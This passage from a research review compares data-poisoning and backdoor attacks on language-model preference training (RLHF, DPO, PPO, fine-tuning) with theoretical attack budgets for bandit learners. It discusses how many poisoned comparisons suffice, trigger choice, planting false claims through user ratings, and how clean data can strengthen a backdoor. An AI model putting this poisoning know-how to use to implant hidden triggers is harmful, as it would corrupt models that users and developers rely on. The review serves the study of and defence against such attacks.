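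An attack's measured success also depends on the test prompts. Most backdoor experiments use exactly the same trigger in training and testing. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder test for DPO-trained models, in which the trigger is an angry tone rather than a fixed word or phrase. It poisons the training data with one set of angry expressions and measures success on others that the model has never seen. An attack that only taught the model to recognise particular phrases would fail this test, even though it would pass the usual one.

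### Newer models and larger datasets

The share of poisoned data needed for an attack has shifted in different directions as models have improved. For triggered attacks on DPO with randomly chosen comparisons, it fell from 4–5% on Llama 2 to 1.5–2% on Qwen3 1.7B. For PPO, it seems to have risen from 5% on Llama 2 to more than 5% on Llama 3 and Qwen3 when the attacker poisons only the preference data.

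The change in models may not have caused either shift. The 2026 researchers updated all the weights during DPO, which may let a model absorb poison more easily, while Pathmanathan and colleagues trained with LoRA. The two groups also used different triggers and measures of harm, and the newer experiment included the rates between 1% and 4% that the older one skipped. A fair comparison would run the same attack on old and new models with the same settings. *PoisonBench* comes closest to this, and the newer models in it are sometimes more vulnerable than the older ones and sometimes less.

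All the models in these experiments have publicly downloadable weights, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. The datasets have not grown with the models. The 2026 experiment on Llama 3 and Qwen3 used the same part of HH-RLHF that Rando and Tramèr used in 2023, and the two largest datasets in the table, with 330,000 and 349,000 comparisons, come from experiments published in 2023 and 2024. None of the thresholds in the table comes from repeating one attack on datasets of different sizes, so the table can't show whether an attacker needs a fixed share or a fixed number of comparisons.

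## How large is the gap once both are put in the same units?

The gap largely disappears at the size of a common preference dataset. A logarithmic budget for 42,537 rounds can come to 2% or 4% of them, which is about the share that attacks on language models have needed in experiments. The gap should grow on larger datasets, but only if poisoning a language model takes a fixed share of the data. Several experiments suggest that triggered attacks instead take a roughly fixed number of examples, although very little of that evidence comes from preference data.

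### From reward changes to labels

Jun and colleagues measure an attack by the total change it makes to the rewards, which can't be read as a number of flipped labels. Their theorem also bounds the number of rounds the attacker alters. That number is easier to compare with a count of poisoned labels, because each round produces one reward, just as each preference comparison produces one label.

Even the number of altered rounds can understate an attack if the attacker may change a reward by any amount. With a safety margin of Δ₀ = 3σ√(log T), UCB picks each rival at most three times. For ten arms and 42,537 rounds, that is at most 27 altered rounds, or 0.06%. But the attacker must push each rival's average nearly 10σ below the target's. That is impossible if feedback is always 0 or 1, because σ is then 0.5 and two averages can differ by at most 1, or 2σ. Someone who can only flip labels might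 manage a margin of σ, so the calculation below uses that.

The horizon T also needs converting, and for a fixed dataset its sensible value is the number of comparisons. A bandit receives feedback in every round, but a language model writes many answers that nobody labels, including all those the reward model scores during PPO. Counting every answer as a round would make any attack look tiny. In the grid simulation described earlier, the attacker would intercept at most 484 cases in a run of 25 million actions, yet change about 41% of the labels.

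The attackers' goals still differ after these conversions. A bandit attacker wants the learner to pick one arm in nearly every round. With two arms and 42,537 rounds, that means at least 99.7% of rounds. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to behave normally on nearly every prompt. Experimenters have also counted much weaker effects as success, such as a reward model that prefers the harmful answer slightly more than half the time.

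A bandit attack has a similar aim to an untriggered attack on a model's ordinary behaviour, the kind that needed 25% of the labels. But it is closer to a backdoor in how much honest feedback it has to overcome, because the bandit soon stops collecting feedback on the rival arms. A backdoor's poisoning rate also depends on the denominator. If only the attacker uses the trigger, 100% of the comparisons that contain it are poisoned, whatever the rate for the whole dataset.

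### The bandit bound at 42,537 comparisons

The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which several of the experiments used, has 42,537 comparisons. Putting that number into the bound for UCB, with Δ₀ = σ, gives:

altered rounds ≤ (K − 1) × (2 + 9 × log 42,537) ≈ (K − 1) × 97.9

The attack by Lyu and colleagues on the dueling bandit algorithm RUCB is closer to preference poisoning, because it only changes comparison results. The table also includes its bound, with the same settings as before (c = 0.6, δ = 0.01 and an enforced win rate of 95%).

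| Arms | UCB, altered rounds | RUCB, flipped results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at most 98 (0.23%) | at most 81 (0.19%) |
| 10 | at most 881 (2.1%) | at most 729 (1.7%) |
| 20 | at most 1,860 (4.4%) | at most 1,539 (3.6%) |

On the same dataset, triggered attacks with randomly chosen comparisons worked at poisoning rates of 0.5% against reward models, 1.5% or 4% against DPO, and 5% against PPO. With ten or twenty arms, the theoretical bandit budget falls in the same range.

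The figures in the table are upper limits, and a real attack may need far fewer changes. In the simulation by Jun and colleagues, UCB chose a non-target arm only twice. The number can't fall that low when feedback is limited to 0 and 1, because UCB then tries each non-target arm about 24 times in 42,537 rounds, however bad that arm's results are. With ten arms, that makes 216 rounds, or 0.5%, although some of the genuine results in those rounds will already be bad and need no editing.

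The budget can also be much larger. On the news site, the target headline's low click rate limited the margin to about one percentage point. With that margin, the bound exceeds 42,537 rounds for a single rival, so it gives the attacker no guarantee.

Treating a language model's behaviours as arms is only an analogy, because a model can write an enormous number of different answers and doesn't keep a separate score for each. One could count "refuse" and "comply" as two arms, or count every style of answer as its own arm. If K, the number of arms, can be chosen freely, the formula can match almost any experiment. About 23 arms would reproduce the 2,130 poisoned comparisons in the PPO attack by Rando and Tramèr, and about 109 would reproduce the 10,600 flips that made Mistral 7B more harmful without a trigger. The overlap means that a logarithmic budget and a threshold of several percent can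 both hold for a dataset this small, but it is not evidence that language models learn like bandits.

The two results would conflict only as the dataset grew. Suppose 881 poisoned comparisons are enough in a dataset of 42,537. The table shows how many an attacker would need in larger datasets if the requirement followed the ten-arm UCB bound, stayed the same, or remained a fixed share of the data.

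| Comparisons | Logarithmic budget | Fixed count | Fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42,537 | 881 (2.1%) | 881 (2.1%) | 881 (2.1%) |
| 425,370 | 1,068 (0.25%) | 881 (0.21%) | 8,810 (2.1%) |
| 4,253,700 | 1,254 (0.03%) | 881 (0.02%) | 88,100 (2.1%) |

After a hundredfold increase in the number of comparisons, the logarithmic budget is only about 40% larger than the fixed count. Changing the model or the trigger often has a larger effect than that, so the two would be hard to tell apart in an experiment. The fixed rate requires at least 70 times as many poisoned comparisons as either. Whether bandit theory and the experiments disagree therefore depends on whether the rate or the count determines if an attack succeeds.

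### Fixed counts in pretraining

The largest test of this question concerns pretraining, when a model first learns to predict ordinary text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

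Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained the opening of a real one, followed by a trigger and a few hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and took an increase of 50 after the trigger to indicate a working attack.

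The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

At each model size, the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, so it could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest undetected. Logarithmic growth would also have been too slow to notice, but growth in proportion to the data would have been obvious.

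Comparing model sizes also changes two things at once, because the larger models had more data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which might hide some of the dilution from the extra data. To separate the effects of size and data, Souly and colleagues also trained the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and twice the usual amount of text. The same number of poisoned documents worked about equally well across this fourfold range.

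In a further test, they resumed the training of Pythia 6.9B with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. The trigger was supposed to make the model switch from English to German. Its success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and much less on the poisoning rate.

### Fixed counts in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Fine-tuning of this kind is closer to RLHF than pretraining is, but it doesn't use comparisons between answers. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

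In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack succeeded, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. However, the added clean data consisted of harmless instructions. The number of examples of refusing harmful requests always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so the test doesn't show what happens when refusals increase too.

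A second test avoids this problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer in German when a question contained a trigger, and the clean data consisted of similar questions with English answers. At all three dataset sizes (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000), the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate. That is 5–9% of the smallest dataset but 0.05–0.09% of the largest. If Souly and colleagues had used only the smallest dataset and reported a percentage, their threshold would look much like the ones for RLHF.

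Souly and colleagues then searched for simple formulas that fit the fine-tuning results. In these formulas, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows like log log n, where n is the dataset size, which is even slower than a logarithmic budget. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed by only about three for Llama and five for GPT-3.5. They warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact form means little.

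The number of poisoned examples needed is stable only if the training procedure stays the same. On the dataset of 1,000 examples, that number rose from 20 to 90 for GPT-3.5 when the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, fell to one-sixteenth of its original value.

The order of the data matters too. When Llama was trained on all the poisoned data first, later training on about 100,000 clean examples almost completely removed the backdoor. A much smaller amount of relevant clean data can work nearly as well. After GPT-3.5 had learned to switch to German, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. These examples trained the model against the attacker's goal more directly than the bulk of the clean data had.

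### Diluting poisoned user feedback

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to RLHF. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only write prompts and rate the model's answers. To plant a false claim, the attacker asks the model to flip a coin and state the claim if it lands heads, or the truth if it lands tails. The attacker then gives a thumbs up whenever the model states the false claim. In one version, the prompt also includes the question the attacker wants the model to answer wrongly later.

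Most of the experiments trained Zephyr-7B with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. One set of attacks planted false financial news, such as a sharp fall in the stock market. The researchers then gave the model questions with one true and one false option. When trained without poisoned data, the model chose the false option 34% of the time. When trained with 100 poisoned items among 10,000 clean ones, it did so 73% of the time.

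In a smaller dataset, with 200 of 2,000 items poisoned, the figure was 81%. The poisoning rate was about ten times that of the larger dataset and the number of poisoned items was double, but the result was only slightly better for the attacker. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned items all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other things and doesn't counter them. If so, a sufficiently narrow claim can go without opposing labels, much as a trigger does.

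The attack was far less successful when the model wrote its own answer. For invented facts, datasets of up to 5,000 items with up to 40% poison had no effect on open-ended answers. With 5,000 of 10,000 items poisoned, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant, and 200 poisoned items among 2,000 produced it in 60% of answers. The model could probably already produce the insecure pattern, so the poison only had to make it more frequent.

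The 16% figure partly reflects the attacker's limited access. When Hillel and colleagues let the attacker write the training examples directly, 200 poisoned examples among 2,000 put the false claim into 93% of open-ended answers. Those 200 had a far larger effect than the 5,000 items from the attacker with limited access, a difference that could not have been predicted from the count or the rate.

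They also repeated the attack on fictional facts with DPO, using 2,000 pairs, a tenth of them poisoned. The effect was much weaker than KTO's, though they call it comparable. The shift on multiple-choice questions was about 11%, and 5% of open-ended answers contained the false claim. With the same data, KTO had raised the multiple-choice figure from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the prompt. They varied the amount of clean data only for KTO, so the result on dilution may not hold for DPO.

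The DPO test in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* showed the same difference between choosing an answer and writing one. The 73% for diluted feedback is a multiple-choice result, and Hillel and colleagues report no comparable success in open-ended answers about the news.

### Does the rate matter more for RLHF?

Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite from their PPO experiments. Two passes at a poisoning rate of 3% worked less well than a single pass at 5%, so they inferred that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees in training.

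At a 3% poisoning rate, about 1,280 prompts contained the trigger, so two passes exposed the model to about 2,550 poisoned prompts, counting repeats. At 5%, one pass exposed the model to about 2,130. The 3% model was less harmful despite its greater exposure.

But a second pass repeats the same prompts and adds no new poisoned comparisons. The 5% attack had about 850 more distinct poisoned comparisons, so the count explains its greater success just as well as the rate does.

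The two runs also used different reward models. The one trained with 3% poison preferred the harmless answer on 38% of triggered test comparisons, compared with 28% for the one trained with 5%. A second pass of PPO can't make the reward model more thoroughly poisoned. To separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned comparisons, one would have to keep the poisoned comparisons the same, add clean ones, and retrain both the reward model and the language model.

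Fu and colleagues provide the most detailed curve for DPO. They poisoned between 0.01% and 5% of HH-RLHF and measured how often three models mentioned Tesla or Trump. In most cases, the logarithm of that frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the poisoning rate. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, the fitted line is:

log(frequency) = 143.37 × rate − 7.41

Each additional percentage point of poison therefore multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The formula gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% with 1% poison and 4.5% with 3%.

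Fu and colleagues' formula doesn't support their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can greatly change a model's behaviour. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it predicts that mentions of Tesla rise only from 0.06% to 0.07% of answers. Most of the increase comes at higher rates, and the increase has to level off eventually. For Llama 3 8B and Trump, where the line fits worst, the formula gives an impossible frequency of 189% at a 3% rate.

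The curve can't show whether the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned comparisons matters, because the training set always contained 160,800 comparisons, so each percentage point always meant 1,608 poisoned ones.

Fu and colleagues also changed the trigger while keeping the poisoning rate at 3%. The attack raised Llama 3 8B's mentions of Tesla by 6 percentage points when the trigger was "What do you think?" and by 97 points when it was "SUDO". An ordinary phrase like "What do you think?" can also occur in clean prompts, where the preferred answers have nothing to do with Tesla. The poisoning rate and count were practically the same in both attacks, so a threshold in either unit applies only to the trigger it was measured with.

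### When more clean data helps the attacker

Two experiments from autumn 2026, again in supervised fine-tuning, kept the amount of poison fixed and varied the amount of clean data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies attackers who contribute poisoned examples so that the finished model will reveal other people's training data. It found that the attack extracted similar amounts of data whatever the size of the fine-tuning dataset.

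Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen an attack. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on requests for bird names. The 600 poisoned examples contained the name Michael and answered with obsolete bird names from a 19th-century book. The clean examples contained other names and answered with bird names still in use. They then asked the trained model about unrelated subjects and checked whether it wrote like someone from the 19th century.

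After training on the 600 poisoned examples alone, the model showed the targeted behavior in 8.1% of its answers to prompts mentioning Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples lowered the poisoning rate from 100% to about 3%, but the model then showed the behavior in 71.9% of its answers to such prompts. It rarely did so for other names.

The model learns from the clean examples what the old-fashioned answers depend on. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the request for a bird always occur together, so the model can learn to associate the old-fashioned style with the bird question. If it does, the style won't appear when Michael asks about something else. Once the training data also includes thousands of bird questions with modern answers, only the name can explain the difference. Clarke and colleagues show that a simple regression with a penalty on large weights behaves in the same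 way.

More training on the poison can't replace this contrast. In another experiment, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect, even with as many training steps as the largest mixture received. Mixing those examples with 100,000 clean ones produced a backdoor that worked 72% of the time. Using twenty times as much poison without clean data raised the success rate to at most 4%.

The attacker still needs enough poisoned examples. When Clarke and colleagues ran the bird experiment on another model, Gemma 3 4B, the attack worked 77% of the time with 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, but only 8% of the time with 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size. The attack was also weaker when the clean data consisted of unrelated instructions.

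A typical preference dataset already contains far more clean comparisons than poisoned ones, so the contrast is probably there from the start, and adding more clean data may not help the attacker further. Neither of these experiments used comparisons, and none of the DPO or PPO experiments described so far increased the dataset size while keeping the poison count fixed.

### Damage that depends on the rate

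A fixed count is less plausible when the attacker wants to change a model's behaviour on everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting ordinary text when part of their pretraining data was corrupt. There was no trigger. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, and found that the damage roughly followed a power law:

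relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (poisoning rate)^a

If the dataset grew tenfold but the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, the poisoning rate would fall to a tenth and the damage would shrink by a factor of 10^a. This is only a rough guide, because Halder and colleagues found that C and a both vary with model size and training length.

Clean text counteracts this kind of attack because it trains the model in the behavior the attacker wants to spoil. Unpoisoned comparisons have the same effect when the attacker wants the model to be harmful on ordinary prompts. That attack required poisoning 25% of the labels for Mistral 7B, so it would probably still require a large share in a bigger dataset of the same kind.

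## Does the reward model smooth the poison away?

The reward model mostly does not smooth the poison away when the attack uses a trigger. Rando and Tramèr examined the two stages of RLHF separately and found that a reward model learned most of the poison at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but the language model trained against it changed only at 5%. The attack therefore lost most of its strength during PPO, not in the reward model. Attacks on DPO can weaken in a similar way, even though DPO has no separate reward model.

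### What smoothing would mean

A bandit keeps a separate average for each arm, so a corrupted reward for one headline does not affect its estimate of another. A reward model scores every answer to every prompt with the same parameters, so clean labels on similar comparisons also influence how it scores the answers in a falsely labelled one. The smoothing hypothesis is that these clean labels weaken the false label's effect.

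Suppose ten similar prompts have 100 labels each, with 75 for answer A and 25 for answer B. If a learner estimates the reward difference separately for each prompt, an attacker can give B the majority on one prompt by flipping 26 of its labels from A to B. If the learner fits one reward difference to all ten prompts, the same 26 flips leave A with 724 of the 1,000 labels, and the estimated difference falls only from 1.10 to 0.96.

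Reversing the shared estimate takes 251 label flips and reverses all ten prompts at once. Reversing the prompts one at a time would take 260 flips in total. Shared parameters therefore protect a single prompt well, but they hardly change the share of labels an attacker needs to flip to change behaviour on all prompts.

They can also spread the damage. As Yang and colleagues showed for linear models, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector. For comparison i in a reward model, that vector is Δψᵢ, the winner's features minus the loser's. In one training step of size η, the flip therefore changes the winner's lead in some other comparison j by:

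−η × (Δψᵢ · Δψⱼ)

This product is zero for two arms of a bandit but large and positive for two similar comparisons, so a false label on one comparison also reduces the correct answer's lead in the other. How well a clean label on j protects i depends on the same product, so a model that gets this protection is also exposed to false labels on j. In a neural network, the formula holds only approximately, and only for one training step at a time.

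Attackers can exploit this, as Wu and colleagues did in their 0.3% attack by flipping labels on near-identical answers. *SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to make a more deliberate choice of which preference data to alter. The same features can guide someone who wants to clean the data or poison it with few changes.

### Where the poison gets lost

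In the reward models that Rando and Tramèr trained, parameter sharing both hindered the attack and helped it spread. Without poisoning, the 7B model picked the harmless answer in 73.1% of ordinary test comparisons and 73.3% of those with the trigger. The model had learned from clean comparisons to prefer harmless answers, and it kept that preference even after a trigger word that none of them contained. An attacker had to overcome this preference, and 212 poisoned comparisons were enough to do so on new test prompts, although clean comparisons outnumbered them by about 200 to one. The poisoning could not have affected those prompts if the model had learned a separate score for every prompt.

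The table sets the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts beside the result of one pass of PPO.

| Poisoning rate | Reward model's accuracy with the trigger | Attack on the language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | – |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | Not reported |
| 1% | 42.3% | Failed |
| 3% | 38.2% | Failed |
| 4% | 30.4% | Failed |
| 5% | 28.2% | Worked |
| 10% | 27.2% | Worked, with a stronger effect |

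Two-thirds of the total fall in accuracy had already happened at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. If the reward model had smoothed the poison away, accuracy at that rate would have stayed near 73%.

The language model's behaviour changed between poisoning rates of 4% and 5%, but the reward model's accuracy fell by only 2.2 points, or about 50 of the 2,200 test comparisons, which could be noise. The 13B reward model's accuracy varied just as much with no clear trend, from 29.5% at a poisoning rate of 3% to 31.4% at 4% and 28.7% at 5%. Accuracy therefore can't explain why PPO succeeded at one rate and failed at the other.

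### Why PPO might not pick it up

One possible reason is that accuracy doesn't measure how strongly the reward model prefers the harmful answer. A reward lead of 0.05 and a lead of 0.5 count as the same mistake, but they affect PPO very differently. If PPO fully optimised its objective, a lead of Δ would multiply the odds of the harmful answer by exp(Δ/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With β = 0.1 and a model that initially gives the harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, a lead of 0.05 raises that rate to about 0.16%, and a lead of 0.5 raises it to about 13%. The penalty therefore also limits the effect of weakly poisoned rewards.

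Rando and Tramèr found that the harmful answer's lead in reward grew with the poisoning rate. As the rate rose, the trigger began to reverse even the comparisons in which the reward model had most clearly favoured the harmless answer. The clean labels may therefore still smooth the poison in a weaker sense, keeping the harmful answer's lead small without erasing it. The plots don't show how large the leads were in units of reward, because Rando and Tramèr rescaled them before plotting.

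The language model may also write too few harmful answers for PPO to reward. PPO learns only from answers the model produces, so a high score for compliance has no effect on a model that always refuses. Suppose again that the model complies with one triggered prompt in a thousand, and writes one answer per prompt. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, one pass of PPO contains 212 triggered prompts, and the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 19%. At 5%, it contains 2,130 triggered prompts, and the chance is 88%. Once PPO has rewarded a few harmful answers, the model writes more of them, which PPO can then reward too.

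Because both stages used the same prompts, raising the poisoning rate strengthened the reward model's bias and also gave the language model more chances to encounter it. The 5% threshold reflects both effects. A developer who used fresh prompts for PPO would remove the trigger from that stage.

This would also explain why, in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, the attack through PPO worked on the larger models only when the researchers also poisoned some fine-tuning examples. Those examples may have supplied the first harmful answers for PPO to reward.

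Finally, PPO may have stopped too early. The 3% attack succeeded with a second pass of PPO, so its reward model was already poisoned enough to change the language model with more training. This is the clearest evidence that the 5% figure depends partly on the training schedule.

PPO blocks weak poison, but it also seems to generalise poison that is strong enough to get through. When Rando and Tramèr trained models only by supervised fine-tuning, on data with 5% or 10% poison, the backdoor did not spread to new prompts and topics. It spread only in models that went through PPO.

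### How strong the bias has to be

Baumgärtner and colleagues looked for the point at which a poisoned reward model starts to affect the language model. They paired each planted answer, such as one that praises Pfizer, with the answer raters had originally preferred, and counted how often the reward model scored the planted one higher. None of these pairs were in the reward models' training data.

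On HH-RLHF, clean reward models chose the planted answer in 22% of pairs on average and poisoned ones in 88%. On the Stanford data, the figure rose from 65% to 90%. Across the 24 attacks, the more often a reward model chose the planted answer, the more often the final language model wrote one. This correlation strengthened with each round of Best-of-N.

With one exception, every attack failed if the reward model scored the planted answer higher in less than 82.8% of pairs, so a simple majority was not enough. Best-of-N may explain this, because the language model trains only on the top answer out of 32. Suppose one of the 32 is planted, and treat its comparisons with the other 31 as independent. A reward model that scores it higher 80% of the time would rank it first on about 0.1% of prompts, and one that does so 95% of the time would rank it first on about 20%. Real comparisons are not independent,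 since an answer with a high score tends to outscore all the others, so the true contrast is less extreme.

The 82.8% threshold is specific to these runs. The exception was an attempt to plant criticism of Coca-Cola, which reached 11.2% of top-ranked answers with a reward model at only 71.4%. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that more rounds might let other weakly poisoned reward models succeed too. Passing the threshold also didn't guarantee success. On the Stanford data, half of the attempts to plant criticism failed, although the reward models chose the criticism in 88.5% of pairs on average.

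Baumgärtner and colleagues also measured how often the language model produced the planted content before Best-of-N began. Every attack succeeded when that share was above 5.3%. A set of 32 answers has an 83% chance of including the planted content at least once when the share is 5.3%, but only a 15% chance when it is 0.5%. When none of the 32 answers includes it, the reward model has no planted answer to select.

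They conclude that someone who can poison only the reward model would probably need the clean language model to mention the target more than 5.3% of the time. The data show only that attacks above that rate succeeded, which doesn't establish that all attacks below it must fail.

A further test shows that the poisoned reward model was amplifying the poison. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model rank answers from the poisoned language models. In the early rounds, it rarely put a planted answer first, even though such answers were available and the poisoned reward model favoured them. That changed only once most answers mentioned the target. The researchers did not train a language model on the clean model's choices, but those choices would have reinforced the poison far less at the start.

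### Training without a reward model

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning with randomly chosen examples had a threshold of about 4–5% for both DPO and PPO. They also compared the two methods directly at a poisoning rate of 10%. The attack was about as effective on a model given one pass of reward-model training and one pass of PPO as on a model given two passes of DPO. These results suggest that a separate reward model is not the main source of protection, since DPO doesn't use one and would otherwise be much easier to poison.

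This comparison tests only whether having a separate reward model matters. DPO also fits one set of parameters to all the preference pairs, so clean labels can dilute false ones there too.

By contrast, in the newer *Sequential Data Poisoning*, the attack on Qwen3 1.7B worked through DPO at a 1.5% poisoning rate but failed through PPO even at 10%. Training with a reward model and PPO can therefore remove much more of the poison's effect than DPO does. The comparison doesn't separate the reward model's contribution from PPO's, but the stage-by-stage results on Llama 2 suggest that PPO is more likely to be responsible.

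When the attacker used a clean model to choose which examples to poison, the poisoning rate needed against DPO fell to about 0.5%. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that a similar method had not helped against PPO, and they suspect that PPO's two-stage structure makes it more robust to efficient attacks.

Rando and Tramèr's reward models offer mixed support for this. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, poisoning the conversations with the largest gap in harmfulness left the reward model's accuracy at 49.1%, compared with 42.5% for random choice, so selecting examples gave no advantage even before PPO began. At 3%, selection did help, lowering accuracy to 29.0%, about what random choice achieved at 5%. If the attack was still no stronger after PPO, something other than the reward model's accuracy was limiting it.

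*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* shows a similar loss in a set-up with no reward model. The attack is meant to make a model volunteer negative opinions whenever a prompt concerns AI. Before DPO, Pythia-2.8B gave the attacker's answer the higher probability in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B in 1.3%. After DPO with 10% poison, both did so for nearly all the poisoned pairs. But on new prompts about AI, Pythia expressed the negative opinion only 30% of the time and Qwen 7%, up from 1% for each.

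A model can rank one answer above another and still be unlikely to write it. If training raises the attacker's answer to one chance in a million and lowers its rival to one in ten million, the model ranks the pair as the attacker wants but will almost never write either answer. Some of the loss may instead come from the model memorising some training pairs without learning the general rule, since the experiment measured preferences on those pairs and behaviour on new prompts. The published figures give only the share of pairs that the model ranked as the attacker wanted, so they don't show whether the preferences were strong or slight.

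### Smoothing a bandit's choices

Bandit researchers have proposed a defence that also goes by the name of smoothing, but it works differently. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, an extended version of the paper on attacking UCB, accepts that an attacker who sees the learner's choices can cheaply defeat any low-regret algorithm. Zuo therefore gives up on low regret and aims for a fixed fraction of the best possible reward:

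total reward ≥ (1 − ε) × (best possible reward) − (a term that grows more slowly than T)

The simpler of the two proposed algorithms picks the arm with the best recorded average most of the time, and each other arm with a fixed probability ε/K. It meets the guarantee over a long enough run if the attacker's budget grows more slowly than T.

Zuo simulated 100,000 rounds with two arms that succeed 50% and 20% of the time. The attacker could erase 1,000 successes and erased every success from the better arm until the budget ran out, after about 2,000 picks of that arm. After roughly 1,300 more picks without tampering, the arm's recorded average rises above 20% and the learner returns to it. With ε = 0.1, the learner picks the apparently worse arm in 5% of rounds, so by this arithmetic those 3,300 picks take about 67,000 rounds. After that, the learner still explores the arm that really is worse,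 which lowers the reward by about 3%. Exploring twice as often would halve the recovery time and double that loss.

Zuo's other algorithm, the quantal response, makes an arm's chance depend on how far its average trails the best one:

chance of picking an arm ∝ exp(λ × its average / the best average), where λ = 2 log(K/ε)

With the same two arms and ε = 0.1, it would pick the worse arm only 2.7% of the time in normal use. But it would pick an arm only 0.25% of the time once the attacker had pushed that arm's average to zero, and the attacker's budget would then last about 800,000 rounds.

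Wang, Liu and colleagues take a different approach to the same kind of attacker in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. They design algorithms whose regret guarantees weaken gradually as the attack budget grows, with versions for known and unknown budgets.

Zuo's algorithms smooth the learner's choices but not its estimates. Each arm still has its own average, so clean feedback on one arm doesn't correct another arm's average. The algorithms protect the learner by returning to arms that look bad and collecting more rewards from them. A reward model smooths the estimates instead, and it gets no more labels after offline training.

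Like the quantal response, PPO leaves answers with lower rewards some chance of appearing, because its target model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β). But the bandit recovers because the attacker eventually runs out of budget and later rewards are uncorrupted. In PPO, the poisoned reward model is already fixed, so it gives an answer the same wrong score however often the language model produces it.

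## Do large batches and few training rounds explain the gap?

Training in a single round helps explain why it takes so many flipped labels to reverse a model's ordinary behaviour. It doesn't explain why triggered attacks have needed up to 5% of the data, because those attacks face few opposing labels. In theory, reducing the number of updates also adds little protection, since a bandit that updates about a dozen times can do nearly as well as one that updates tens of thousands of times, and an attacker needs nearly as small a budget to corrupt it.

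### Why rounds should matter

Once an attacker has made a rival headline look bad, a bandit shows that headline to fewer visitors, leaving fewer clicks for the attacker to erase. Yang and colleagues attribute the small budget of their attack on online RLHF to the same effect, although their learner collects raters' repeated comparisons of a trajectory in a single block and then reuses the stored result.

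A fixed dataset doesn't shrink in this way, because raters have already compared all the answers. Online RLHF and iterative DPO lie in between if people label each round. The comparisons within a round are fixed, but the next round compares answers from the updated model. If that model now rarely refuses harmful requests, honest raters have few refusals to vote for.

Extra training rounds can reduce the number of labels an attacker must flip only if there are opposing labels to overcome. A nonsense trigger has no opposing labels in the first round, so a second round can't reduce them. The batch hypothesis is therefore relevant to the 25% poisoning rate that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed without a trigger, but much less relevant to the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed for a backdoor.

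### An illustration with 60,000 comparisons

Suppose, as a made-up example, that developers collect 60,000 comparisons in rounds of equal size. Some comparisons include the opposing answer, such as a refusal, and raters always prefer it. The attacker must flip half of those comparisons, and after each round the model gives the opposing answer less often.

| Rounds | Comparisons per round | Share with the opposing answer | Flips | Share of all labels |
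|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 50% | 15,000 | 25% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 50%, 20%, 5% | 7,500 | 12.5% |
| 60 | 1,000 | 50%, then halving each round | about 500 | 0.8% |

The first round accounts for two-thirds of the flips in the three-round case and half of them in the sixty-round case. The attacker can't avoid these flips, because the model hasn't yet changed. The size of the first round can therefore matter more than the number of rounds. If the three rounds had 1,000, 9,000 and 50,000 comparisons, with the same shares as before, the attacker would need only 2,400 flips (4%).

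### How fast the opposing answer disappears

The illustration assumes that the opposing answer becomes rarer, but flipping half of the labels only produces a tie, which does not push the model toward either answer. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, describe a training loop that can be used to calculate the change instead of assuming it. In their loop, users choose among a model's outputs, and the next model learns to reproduce the chosen ones.

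Take a simple version with two kinds of output, shown to users in pairs. Let p be the opposing kind's share of the model's outputs, and q the share of mixed pairs that it wins after the attack. Then:

fall in p over one round = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)

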